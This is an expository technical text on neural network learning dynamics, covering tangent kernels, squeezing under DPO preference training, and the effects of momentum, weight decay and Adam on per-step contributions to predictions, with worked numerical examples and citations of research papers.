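The formula averages only the query point's gradient. It uses the loss gradients $g_{it}$ and the weight gradients of the training examples from the start of the step, because the algorithm computed the update from those values. The formula therefore treats the same image differently depending on whether it is the query point or in the batch.

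The first version of the theorem required the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arranged by setting the last layer's weights to zero. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, dropped this condition by starting the sum from the network's initial prediction at the query point, as the telescoping model does. The averaged gradient works for any update, including AdamW's, so the choice of optimiser matters only when one splits the update among training examples.

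Evaluating the network before and after a step and subtracting gives the step's exact contribution with less computation than averaging the gradient. Comparing the ordinary estimate with this difference shows at which steps the estimate is poor, so one can average the gradient only at those steps. The averaged gradient is useful because it divides the exact contribution among training examples or weights without leaving a remainder.

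The same exact total can be divided in more than one way. Bell and colleagues point out that other paths between the two weight vectors work equally well, such as changing one weight at a time. In the first step of the two-weight network, the straight line assigns 0.0431 of the change to $u$ and 0.1556 to $v$. If $u$ changes first and $v$ second, the shares are 0.0375 and 0.1613. In the reverse order they are 0.0488 and 0.15. Each pair sums to 0.19875, apart from rounding. The straight line is a natural choice because it treats all the weights alike, but it is still a convention, since training jumps from one set of weights to the next.

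### Measurements of the correction

For most networks the average gradient has no simple formula, so a computer approximates it by evaluating the gradient at many points along the line. ReLU networks need particular care because their gradients can jump partway through a step. Suppose a neuron's output is $\max(0,w)$ and a step moves $w$ from −0.1 to 0.2, which raises the output from 0 to 0.2. The gradient at the start is 0, so the linearised contribution is 0. The gradient at the midpoint is 1, so using that point alone gives 0.3. Averaging over the midpoints of ten equal sections gives 0.21, and a hundred sections give 0.201. The exact formula still holds when a step crosses the kink at $w=0$, but the numerical average is accurate only if it uses enough points.

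Bell and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial data consisting of three overlapping clouds of 1,000 points each in 100 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to assign points to clouds, using cross-entropy loss and the whole training set at every step. With 100 points along each step, the sum matched the network's outputs to machine precision, the rounding error of computer arithmetic.

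Their second test used a convolutional ReLU network trained on MNIST. They saved the weights at every step and compared the network's predictions with sums that used 1, 10 or 200 points per step. The one-point sum, which uses the gradient at the start of the step as the telescoping model does, did not match the network closely. The match was accurate with 200 points, and they described the result as very sensitive to the accuracy of the average. They showed the gap in plots and did not give a single error figure. Bell later called the error of the one-point version "highly unstable".

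This seems to conflict with the negligible errors that Jeffares and colleagues measured, also on MNIST. The experiments differed in architecture, loss and batch size, and Jeffares and colleagues chose step sizes small enough for the approximation to work. Neither group varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made the difference. Both results are consistent with the error formula. The start-of-step gradient can be accurate in one run and poor in another, so a test on one network does not show that the method is accurate on a different one.

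### The cost of the calculation

Jeffares and colleagues needed gradients for all training and test examples, which take up a lot of memory. For 2,000 examples and 50,000 weights, the gradients are 100 million numbers per step, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. With a billion weights, the same number of examples would need 8 terabytes per step. A network with several outputs needs a separate gradient for each output.

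Each 5,000-step run of the accuracy test took about 15 minutes, and each 100,000-step run of the MNIST grokking experiment took about five hours. The double descent experiments needed the most computation, covering 22 network widths, from 1 to 5,000 hidden neurons, with up to 300,000 steps each. In one setting, running all 22 widths took an average of 36 hours per seed. These networks are small by present standards, and the researchers expect the method to require too much computation for very large networks and datasets without further approximations.

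The averaged gradient requires extra computation only at the query points. Suppose each batch has 200 examples and each average uses 200 points. The number of gradients per step then rises from 201 to 400 for one query point, and from 1,200 to 200,200 for 1,000 query points. The correction is therefore practical for explaining a few predictions but computationally demanding for studying a whole test set.

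If the network is smooth, averaging just the gradients at the two ends of each step is a compromise that takes little extra computation. The gradient at the end of one step is also the gradient at the start of the next, so the whole run needs only one extra gradient per query point. The error of each step shrinks with the cube of the update's length instead of the square. The end-point average is exact in the two-weight network, but in the ReLU example it gives 0.15 instead of 0.2.

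### Shortcuts and their losses

Someone who needs only the total contribution of each step does not have to form gradients. Automatic differentiation software can calculate how fast an output changes as the weights move in a given direction, using about as much compute as running the network a few times. When that direction is the weight update, the result is the linearised contribution. Wang's predictions relied on derivatives of this kind. This method saves the most memory, but it gives only one number per step and query point, and does not divide that number among training examples or weights.

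Saving the weights only occasionally also reduces the work. Using one gradient for a block of steps makes the estimate less accurate, as the previous section showed, but averaging the gradient along a straight line removes that error too, because the line can connect any two sets of weights. In the two-weight network, the midpoint between the initial weights and those after two steps gives a total change of 0.4159, which is exact to four decimal places. However, the total for a block doesn't show which step caused the change, and dividing it among training examples requires their gradients at the steps in between. Using gradients from the saved weights instead assumes that the gradients hardly changed within the block, which is least likely to be true early in training or when the weights are oscillating.

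Other shortcuts reduce the computation needed for the tangent kernel, the inner product of two weight gradients. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a fast approximation to it, published by Mohamadi and colleagues in 2023, might make larger networks practical, but they did not test it. The approximation combines a network's outputs into one before taking the gradient. This saves a great deal of computation when there are many classes but blurs the differences between them, and it saves none for single-output networks, which most of the experiments here use.

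Random projection shortens each gradient by replacing it with $k$ random weighted sums of its entries, using the same random weights for every gradient. Inner products between the shortened gradients match the original ones on average, with a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of the two original gradients' magnitudes. With $k=10{,}000$, a gradient with a billion entries shrinks from 4 gigabytes to 40 kilobytes, and the typical error is about 1 per cent of that product. This works well for pairs of examples with similar gradients. If two gradients are almost perpendicular, their true inner product may be smaller than the error, so even the sign of the estimate is unreliable. A shortened gradient also no longer shows which of the network's weights carried the effect.

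Projection can also keep the directions in which the training gradients vary most. On MNIST and on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, Bell found that relatively few directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the weight gradients. But Bell cautions that choosing directions by variation alone may not be enough, because their importance depends on how much they contribute to the predictions. A direction in which the gradients vary little across the training set may still matter at an unusual query point, where the error from omitting it would be hard to notice without the full calculation.

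## What decides the size and direction of one step's contribution

Substituting the plain SGD update into the linearised contribution shows what each training example in the batch adds to it:

$$\Delta\tilde f_t(x)=-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}K_t(x,x_i)\,g_{it},\qquad K_t(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i).$$

The tangent kernel $K_t(x,x_i)$ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at the inputs $x$ and $x_i$. The linearised contribution of one step is minus the step size times the batch average of the tangent kernel multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at $x_i$. Jeffares and colleagues use this form to link each prediction to individual training examples. The formula is different for momentum and Adam because their updates also depend on gradients from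 earlier steps.

The step size scales the whole contribution, and the loss gradient gives the error on the training example. The tangent kernel determines how much of the correction carries over to the query point. It is positive when the weight gradients of the two predictions point in broadly the same direction. The step pushes both predictions the same way if the kernel is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative. The query point's correct answer does not appear in the formula, so a step can make that prediction better or worse.

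In the two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$, with $u=1$ and $v=0.5$, the gradient at $x$ is $(0.5x,\,x)$. Its inner product with the gradient at the training input 1 is $0.25x+x=1.25x$. With the loss gradient of −1.5 and the step size of 0.1 used before, the linearised contribution of the first step is $0.1\times1.5\times1.25x=0.1875x$.

| Query point | Gradient there | Tangent kernel with the training input | Linearised contribution | Exact contribution |
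|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | +0.1875 | +0.19875 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2.5 | +0.375 | +0.3975 |
| −1 | (−0.5, −1) | −1.25 | −0.1875 | −0.19875 |

The only error in the batch was a prediction that was too low, yet the training step lowers the prediction at −1. This network can only produce straight lines through the origin, so raising the line on one side lowers it on the other.

The kernel also explains why the small ReLU network in the first section responded so differently from two starting points that gave the same output on every input. The kernel between the query point and the training input is 2.5 with $u=1$ and $v=0.5$, and 8.125 with $u=2$ and $v=0.25$. With the same error and step size, the estimated changes are 0.25 and 0.81, respectively.

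### Steps that leave a prediction unchanged

If the network already fits every example in the batch, all the loss gradients are zero, so plain SGD does not move the weights and no prediction changes.

A step can also change the weights without contributing to the prediction at the query point, if the gradient there is perpendicular to the gradients on the batch. For example, a network might have two hidden ReLU neurons, one active only for positive inputs and the other only for negative inputs. A positive and a negative input then have no active weights in common, so their tangent kernel is zero. Adding an output bias would add 1 to the kernel of every pair, because the output's derivative with respect to that bias is 1 at every input. Perpendicular gradients guarantee only that the linearised contribution is zero, and the prediction may still move slightly if the output is nonlinear in the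 weights.

Finally, the contributions of examples in a batch can cancel. Suppose the two-weight network trains on the input 1 with label 2 and the input −1 with label 1. Its predictions are 0.5 and −0.5, both too low by 1.5. At the query point 1, the two examples contribute $+0.09375$ and $-0.09375$, so the prediction stays at 0.5. The network already has the smallest total squared error that a line through the origin can have on these two examples.

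### The timetable under a constant kernel

The kernel form shows not only how far a prediction moves but also when, provided that the kernel stays constant. Suppose that the loss is squared error and every step uses all $n$ training examples. Let $r_t$ be the list of gaps between labels and predictions after step $t$, and $K$ the $n\times n$ table of kernel values between training inputs. Each step then changes the gaps according to

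$$r_t=r_{t-1}-\frac{\eta}{n}K\,r_{t-1}.$$

An eigenvector of $K/n$ is a pattern of gaps across the training examples that multiplication by $K/n$ only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. Each step multiplies the part of the gaps that follows this pattern by $1-\eta\lambda$. If that part starts with size $c$, the movement at step $t$ is

$$\eta\lambda\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{t-1}\,c.$$

Closing half the gap takes one step when $\eta\lambda=0.5$, 14 steps when it is 0.05, and about 693 when it is 0.001. As long as $\eta\lambda$ is below 1, each pattern moves most at the first step and less after that.

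Suppose two similar inputs, A and B, have labels 1 and 0, and both predictions start at 0. The kernel is 1.1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two, and the step size is 0.5. One eigenvector then has equal gaps for A and B, with $\eta\lambda=0.5$, and the other has gaps equal in size but opposite in sign, with $\eta\lambda=0.05$.

| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
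| Prediction at A (label 1) | 0 | 0.275 | 0.561 | 0.756 | 0.962 |
| Prediction at B (label 0) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.376 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

The network learns the average of the two labels quickly and the difference between them slowly. The prediction for B starts out correct, moves away from the correct value for four steps because B is similar to A, and then takes dozens of steps to return.

Predictions for query points outside the training data change on the same schedule, because they change only in response to the training gaps. If a query point has a kernel value of 1 with both A and B, its prediction depends only on the average of their gaps. The prediction moves toward 0.5 and covers half the distance in the first step.

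*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding equation for infinitely small steps and any differentiable loss. If the kernel is constant, the kernel and the current predictions are enough to calculate how the predictions will move, without the weights. For losses other than squared error, the loss gradient is generally not proportional to the gap between prediction and target, so the parts of the error no longer shrink at fixed rates.

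### Large contributions behind a small net change

The prediction at B starts at 0, changes during training, and returns to 0. Adding up the contributions from each training example until both labels fit shows why.

| | From example A | From example B | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at A | +3.025 | −2.025 | +1 |
| Prediction at B | +2.475 | −2.475 | 0 |

A and B each contribute more than twice the distance between the labels, in opposite directions. Most of this builds up slowly. At step 15, for example, A contributes +0.055 to the prediction at B, and B contributes −0.067. As long as the two gaps are almost equal and opposite, each example cancels most of the other's effect, and only the small remainder changes the prediction. A training example can therefore have a large effect even when the net change is near zero.

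Cancellation also makes the final prediction sensitive to small differences in similarity. If a query point's kernel is 0.9 with both examples, A contributes 2.475 and B contributes −2.025, for a net change of 0.45. If the kernel with B were 10 per cent larger, the net change would be about 0.25.

### When the kernel changes during training

In the two-weight network, the kernel of the training input with itself is $u^2+v^2$. This kernel grows during the first step, so the second linearised contribution is larger than the first even though the error has shrunk. With a constant kernel, the second contribution would have been 0.164 instead of 0.2054. When the kernel changes, the largest movement does not have to come first, and the fast and slow patterns also change.

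Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, followed such a change in a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that learned to add whole numbers modulo 29. This network is known to solve the task with sine and cosine waves. The leading block of 56 eigenvectors matched waves in the two separate numbers, even before training. The next block came to match waves in their sum and difference. Its overlap with the sum waves was small at the start and grew fastest around the onset of grokking, when performance on the test data began to improve late in training. Training had therefore created some of the kernel's main patterns, which a calculation with the initial kernel would have missed. The network trained with AdamW, so the eigenvalues do not translate directly into the speeds given above.

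The choice of loss also affects how much the kernel changes. Under cross-entropy with ordinary class labels, a network can fit the data perfectly only if its outputs grow without limit, which eventually moves the weights far from their initial values. Plenk and colleagues proved that the kernel of a very wide network still stays almost constant if a penalty holds the weights near those values, or if the labels give every class some probability.

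### Why confident predictions move little

Many classifiers pass their raw output $z$, the logit, through a sigmoid function to get a probability $p=\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and only 0.0099 at $p=0.01$ or 0.99. By the chain rule, this slope multiplies the weight gradient at each input, so the tangent kernel of the probabilities is

$$K^{p}(x,x_i)=p(x)\big(1-p(x)\big)\;p(x_i)\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\;K^{z}(x,x_i),$$

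where $K^z$ is the kernel of the logits. A confident prediction at the query point is hard to move, and a confident prediction on a training example has little effect on others. This holds even when the confident prediction is wrong.

Cross-entropy removes one of the two slopes. For a training example with label 1, the loss gradient is $-1/p$, and multiplying it by the slope $p(1-p)$ leaves $-(1-p)$. The table shows, to first order, how far a step on such an example moves the prediction for that same example, in units of the step size times $K^z$.

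| Probability before the step | Change in $p$, squared loss | Change in $p$, cross-entropy | Change in $\ln p$, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (confident, wrong) | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 (confident, right) | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With squared loss, the confidently wrong prediction moves about 320 times less than the undecided one, although its error is twice as large. With cross-entropy, its probability still changes less than the undecided one's, but its log-probability changes about four times as much. *ProFit* (2026) gives a related result for language models, which predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If every combination of logits is sensitive to the weights, the length of the weight gradient for a target token with probability $p$ is at least a constant times $1-p$. Unlikely target tokens therefore produce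 large updates.

The sigmoid can be treated as part of the network or part of the loss. Training is the same either way, but the choice determines which kernel one studies. Plenk and colleagues put the final function into the loss and work with the kernel of the logits, because the kernel of the probabilities changes during training even in very wide networks.

### Three factors in a language model's update

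Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied this kind of analysis to language models. A language model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Let $\pi(x)$ be the list of probabilities for the next token after the text $x$. After a step on the text $x_i$ with the correct next token $y_i$, the log-probabilities at the query point change by

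$$\Delta\log\pi(x)\approx-\eta\;\mathcal A(x)\;\mathcal K(x,x_i)\;\mathcal G(x_i,y_i).$$

The factor $\mathcal G$ is the loss gradient with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, it is the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token. $\mathcal K$ is the tangent kernel of the logits, now a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, because changing one logit at the training text can change any logit at the query point. $\mathcal A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting their average weighted by the current probabilities. This is needed because raising all logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

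A training step on a response adds up the effects of all its tokens. During this kind of training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens rather than from its own output, so the formula applies to one position at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies further by analysing only the first token of the response.

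Ren and Sutherland first illustrated the formula with an image classifier trained on handwritten digits. Training on a 4 raised the predicted probability of "4" for other 4s and for 9s that looked similar, but hardly changed the predictions for dissimilar images. Over many steps, the classifier began to give images of 4s a noticeable probability of being 9s.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of given responses, whereas preference training also lowers the probability of some. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and increases the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The rejected response therefore enters the formula with the opposite sign from the chosen one.

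Reversing the sign has a side effect that Ren and Sutherland call squeezing. Gradient descent on a token's log-probability lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. Suppose there are four possible answers, each logit depends on its own weights, and the step size makes $\eta\mathcal K$ equal to 1 for each logit with itself.

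| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down the unlikely answer D lowers D's probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by more than ten, nearly all of which comes from B and C. Pushing down the likely answer A raises the probability of all the others. For the push on D, the three-factor formula gives log-probability changes of +0.17 for A and −0.33 for B; the true changes are +0.14 and −0.36.

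Ren and Sutherland proved that when a training step pushes down one answer in logistic regression, a model with a single trainable layer and a softmax, that answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains. The effect on the rest depends on the starting distribution. If it is flat, they all gain equally. If one answer dominates, the others tend to lose, and they lose more if the answer being pushed down was already unlikely. DPO often creates this situation because other models or people wrote its responses in advance, and the model being trained may assign low probability to both the preferred and the rejected response.

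### The experiments on language models

To test the account, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They took 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also prepared other types of response, including rephrasings, answers to different questions and shuffled words. They measured the average log-probability of each type every 25 updates.

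Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses made them steadily more likely. Rejected responses and rephrasings of the chosen ones became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, although the model never trained on them. Under the formula, similar responses share some of the upward push, but that push weakens as the model fits the chosen response, and the probabilities of all possible responses must still add up to 1. Shuffled words, which have little in common with the chosen response, became less likely throughout.

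Chosen answers to other training questions also became more likely, even when placed after the wrong prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is how fine-tuning strengthens one type of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

Under DPO, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell. The rejected ones fell faster, so the margin between them, which DPO trains the model to increase, kept growing. To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. In ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen only from −130 to −90.

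A remedy that follows from the squeezing account is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, this made the probability of other responses fall more slowly during DPO. In comparisons on 1,000 test prompts, the modified model won 47 per cent before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent as judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60 per cent as judged by Claude 3 Haiku.

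These results fit the formula but do not measure its factors separately. Calculating the full kernel for language models required too much computation, so Ren and Sutherland estimated a lower bound on its size from the observed changes in log-probability. Their argument requires that the relative influence of one example on different query points stays fairly stable. In the digit classifier, where they could calculate the kernel, its overall size changed a great deal but the ranking of the digits stayed roughly the same after the early epochs. The proof of squeezing also covers less than the experiments, because it holds the model's internal features fixed and leaves out the upward push on the chosen response.

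### Similar responses as another cause

The chosen response can also become less likely for a reason that has nothing to do with the softmax's favourite token. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the weight gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A DPO step moves the weights by $\eta c\,(h^+-h^-)$, where the positive factor $c$ shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. The log-probability of the chosen response therefore changes by

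$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\approx\eta c\,\big(h^+\cdot h^+-h^+\cdot h^-\big).$$

The chosen response falls if its kernel with the rejected response is larger than its kernel with itself. For example, if $h^+$ has length 1, $h^-$ has length 3, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, their inner product is 1.5. In units of $\eta c$, the chosen response then falls by 0.5 and the rejected response by 7.5, so the margin still improves by 7.

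*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) attributes the drop in the probability of preferred responses to this kind of similarity. It introduces a score, based on the model's internal representations, that identifies pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are too similar. In models trained to refuse unsafe prompts, the lost probability could shift to responses with the opposite meaning, and removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this. Ren and Sutherland consider the two explanations compatible but did not work out how the effects combine.

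### Later tests of the squeezing effect

The most direct test of the squeezing effect is to reduce the downward push only where the rejected response is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) does this with a factor that shrinks the rejected response's term once the typical probability of its tokens drops below about 10 per cent. The paper reports these changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH.

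| Training method | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | 8.86 |
| DPO with the reduced push | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

Under standard DPO, the model's favourite tokens gained 5.85, consistent with the squeezing account. With the reduced push, the chosen responses no longer fell and the unrelated ones barely fell. This is stronger evidence than the earlier curves because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the result. But it does not fully isolate that cause, because a smaller rejected term also makes the factor $c$ shrink more slowly, which prolongs the upward push on the chosen response. Cal-DPO, a variant that holds the model's scores near fixed targets, raised the chosen responses by 1.03 without reducing the push on the rejected response.

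Ren and Sutherland's remedy did less well in this comparison. It protected unrelated responses to some extent but did not keep the chosen ones from becoming less likely. Their evaluation used a larger model and measured the quality of the responses, so the two results do not conflict. But they suggest that making the rejected responses more likely beforehand is not enough to prevent the collapse.

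*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the one-step formula to models that process both images and text. It attributes squeezing to easy negatives, rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability, because the factor $c$ often does not shrink enough for them to stop the push. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* instead attributes squeezing to curvature, which the first-order formula omits, with errors growing quickly along strongly curved directions of the logits. A training method that avoids these directions improved DPO on models including Mistral-7B.

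The evidence is less direct in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and a checker rewards the correct ones. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and measured how often at least one of 128 attempts solved a competition problem. This rate did not improve steadily with further training, which they attribute to squeezing. They then alternated reinforcement learning with training on a sample of the model's own answers, chosen to favour unlikely ones. On one benchmark, this raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 10 percentage points, to 63 per cent. However, the experiment does not separate squeezing from another possible cause, because rewarding answers that are already likely concentrates probability even without any downward push.

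## How momentum, weight decay and Adam change the contributions

The kernel formula in the previous section assumes plain SGD, but most networks are trained with a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). For any optimiser, the linearised contribution is still the query point's gradient times the weight update. But momentum, weight decay and Adam make the update depend on more than the current batch, which changes how the contribution divides among training examples.

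### Momentum and the cross-time kernel

Let $G_t$ be the batch gradient at step $t$, the average of $g_{it}\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i)$ over the batch. Momentum keeps a running sum $b_t=\beta b_{t-1}+G_t$, which starts at zero, and makes the update $\Delta\theta_t=-\eta b_t$. With $\beta=0.9$, a gradient enters the weights at full strength in its own step, at 90 per cent in the next and at 81 per cent in the one after. Writing out the sum gives

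$$\Delta\tilde f_t(x)=-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{t}\beta^{t-k}\,\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i\in B_k}K_{t,k}(x,x_i)\,g_{ik},\qquad K_{t,k}(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{k-1}}(x_i).$$

The cross-time kernel $K_{t,k}$ multiplies the query point's gradient at the current step by the training example's gradient at an earlier one. Jeffares and colleagues derive the same expression for a version of momentum that also multiplies the sum by $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^t)$, which turns it into a weighted average. A step can therefore change predictions even if the network already fits every example in the batch, because the earlier gradients still move the weights.

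If the weight gradients stay constant and every batch contains the whole training set, the cross-time kernel equals the ordinary kernel. Momentum then just replaces each example's loss gradient with a weighted sum of its past values. If the weight gradients change, the cross-time kernel can have the opposite sign from the kernel at the earlier step, so momentum undoes part of what the earlier step did.

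For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has several inputs, $f(x)=v\cdot\max(0,w\cdot x)$, and the training example and the query point are the same $x$, of length 1. At an earlier step, $v$ was 0.5, $w\cdot x$ was 0.1 and the prediction was too low, so the step raised the neuron's activity, which raised the output. Since then, other examples have pushed $v$ down to −0.4. Momentum from the earlier step keeps raising the neuron's activity, which now lowers the output. The kernel was $0.5^2+0.1^2=0.26$ at the earlier step, but the cross-time kernel is $-0.4\times0.5+0.1\times0.1=-0.19$.

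Jeffares and colleagues raise this possibility but don't measure how often it occurs. It matters only if the gradient changes sign while the old gradient still has much weight. With $\beta=0.9$, that weight falls to 12 per cent of its initial value after 20 steps, and small steps seldom reverse a gradient that quickly.

### Arrival and origin

With momentum, "the contribution of step $t$" can mean either the change in the prediction at step $t$, including the effect of gradients from earlier batches, or the total change that the gradient from step $t$ causes at that step and later ones.

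The two-weight network shows how much these can differ. If we repeat the earlier two-step run with $\beta=0.9$, the first step is the same as without momentum. The second update is the sum of a new part, $(0.08458,\,0.13988)$, and a repeated part, $(0.0675,\,0.135)$, which is 0.9 times the first update. At the query point $x=1$ the gradient is now $(0.65,\,1.075)$, so the new part contributes 0.2054 and the repeated part 0.1890.

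| | From step 1's gradient | From step 2's gradient | Total by arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at step 1 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Arrives at step 2 | 0.1890 | 0.2054 | 0.3944 |
| Total by origin | 0.3765 | 0.2054 | 0.5819 |

The second step contributed about twice as much as the first when contributions are counted by arrival, but the first contributed almost twice as much as the second when they are counted by origin. When momentum repeats the first update at the second step, the repeated update is 10 per cent smaller but contributes slightly more than the original did, because the prediction has become more sensitive to the weights.

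Arrival is the right choice for finding when a prediction changed, and we can check its terms against the exact contributions. Origin is better for finding which data moved the prediction, but its terms are incomplete until training ends, and calculating them requires the cross-time kernel for every later step. Origin also gives less weight to the last batches. With $\beta=0.9$ and constant gradients, a gradient eventually moves the weights by ten times its first push, but the final step's gradient moves them only by that first push.

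### Weight decay

If $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of weight decay, the update rule is

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta G_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta_t=-\eta G_t-\eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

The current weights consist of what remains of the initial weights and of all earlier updates. With a constant step size,

$$\theta_{t-1}=(1-\eta\lambda)^{t-1}\theta_0-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{t-1-k}G_k.$$

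Substituting this into the update and multiplying by the query point's gradient gives three terms:

$$\Delta\tilde f_t(x)=\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\cdot\Big[-\eta G_t\;+\;\eta^2\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{t-1-k}G_k\;-\;\eta\lambda(1-\eta\lambda)^{t-1}\theta_0\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary contribution of the current batch. The sum subtracts a little of what each earlier batch added. The last term shrinks the initial weights. The formula in the main text of Jeffares and colleagues' paper agrees with this one, but the matrix version in their appendix multiplies matrices whose dimensions do not match.

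In the two-weight network, a decay strength of 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 removes 5 per cent of each weight per step. In the first step, the training example contributes +0.1875 and the decay contributes −0.05, which is 10 per cent of the initial prediction of 0.5. This is double the 5 per cent removed from each weight because the output is a product of two weights. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, the linearised contribution of the decay is $-\eta\lambda L$ times the current prediction, so decay pulls every prediction towards zero. In the second step, the decay contributes −0.0641, of which −0.0540 comes from shrinking the initial weights and −0.0100 from shrinking what the first step added.

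*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) analyses a case with no linearisation error, in which the steps are infinitely small and only the last layer decays. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so the decay alone shrinks the prediction towards zero at a rate of $\lambda$ times its value. By time $\tau$, decay has multiplied the initial prediction by $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ and a contribution made at time $s$ by $e^{-\lambda(\tau-s)}$. Late contributions therefore count for more than early ones of the same original size.

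The fraction of the initial weights that remains after training varies greatly between experiments. In the MNIST grokking run of Jeffares and colleagues, about 37 per cent of each initial weight remains after 100,000 steps with a step size of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1. In a transformer discussed below, only 0.04 per cent remains. The initial weights also affect every gradient during training, so these percentages understate their total influence.

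### When momentum offsets the decay

For an old gradient, the momentum and decay terms have opposite signs. Momentum is still adding its effect to the weights while decay is already removing it. Suppose both are in use, the decay acts directly on the weights and the weight gradients are constant. A gradient that is $a$ steps old then enters the current update with a coefficient of approximately

$$-\eta\Big[\beta^{a}-\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta^{a}}{1-\beta}\Big].$$

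With $\beta=0.9$ and $\eta\lambda=0.0001$, the momentum part is larger for the first 65 steps. After that the decay part is larger, and the gradient's effect slowly shrinks for the rest of training. Jeffares and colleagues observe that momentum can offset weight decay, which then acts mainly on the initial weights. The formula shows that this holds for recent gradients but not over a long run.

Optimiser implementations also differ in where they apply weight decay. In a common form of SGD with momentum, the decay term is added to the running sum along with the gradient, so it also contributes to later steps. AdamW keeps the decay separate from the gradient and shrinks the weights directly.

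### Adam's separate scale for each weight

Adam's scale $\phi_t$ for each weight is the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, with a correction for the average having started at zero, plus a small constant. Without momentum, dividing each weight's update by this scale turns the tangent kernel into

$$K^{\phi}_t(x,x_i)=\sum_j\frac{1}{\phi_{t,j}}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

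where the sum runs over the weights. Each weight acts as a feature by which the network compares two inputs, and Adam reduces the importance of features whose gradients have been large. In the first step of the two-weight network, the weight $v$ accounts for 80 per cent of the linearised contribution under plain SGD and for two thirds under Adam.

Adam's rescaling can reverse the sign of a contribution. Suppose the query point's gradient is $(2,-1)$, the training example's is $(1,3)$, and Adam divides the two coordinates by 1 and 3. The ordinary kernel is $2-3=-1$, but Adam's is $2-1=+1$. A step that raises the training example's prediction therefore lowers the query point's prediction under SGD but raises it under Adam.

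The scale also depends on the data, so the contributions of separate examples no longer add up. In its first step, Adam moves each weight by almost exactly the step size $\eta$, however large the gradient is. Suppose two examples contribute 3 and 1 to the gradient for some weight. The batch moves that weight by $\eta$, but so would either example alone. If we hold the scale at its actual value, the examples get shares of $\tfrac34\eta$ and $\tfrac14\eta$. These add up to $\eta$, but neither share equals the effect of training on that example alone or of leaving it out.

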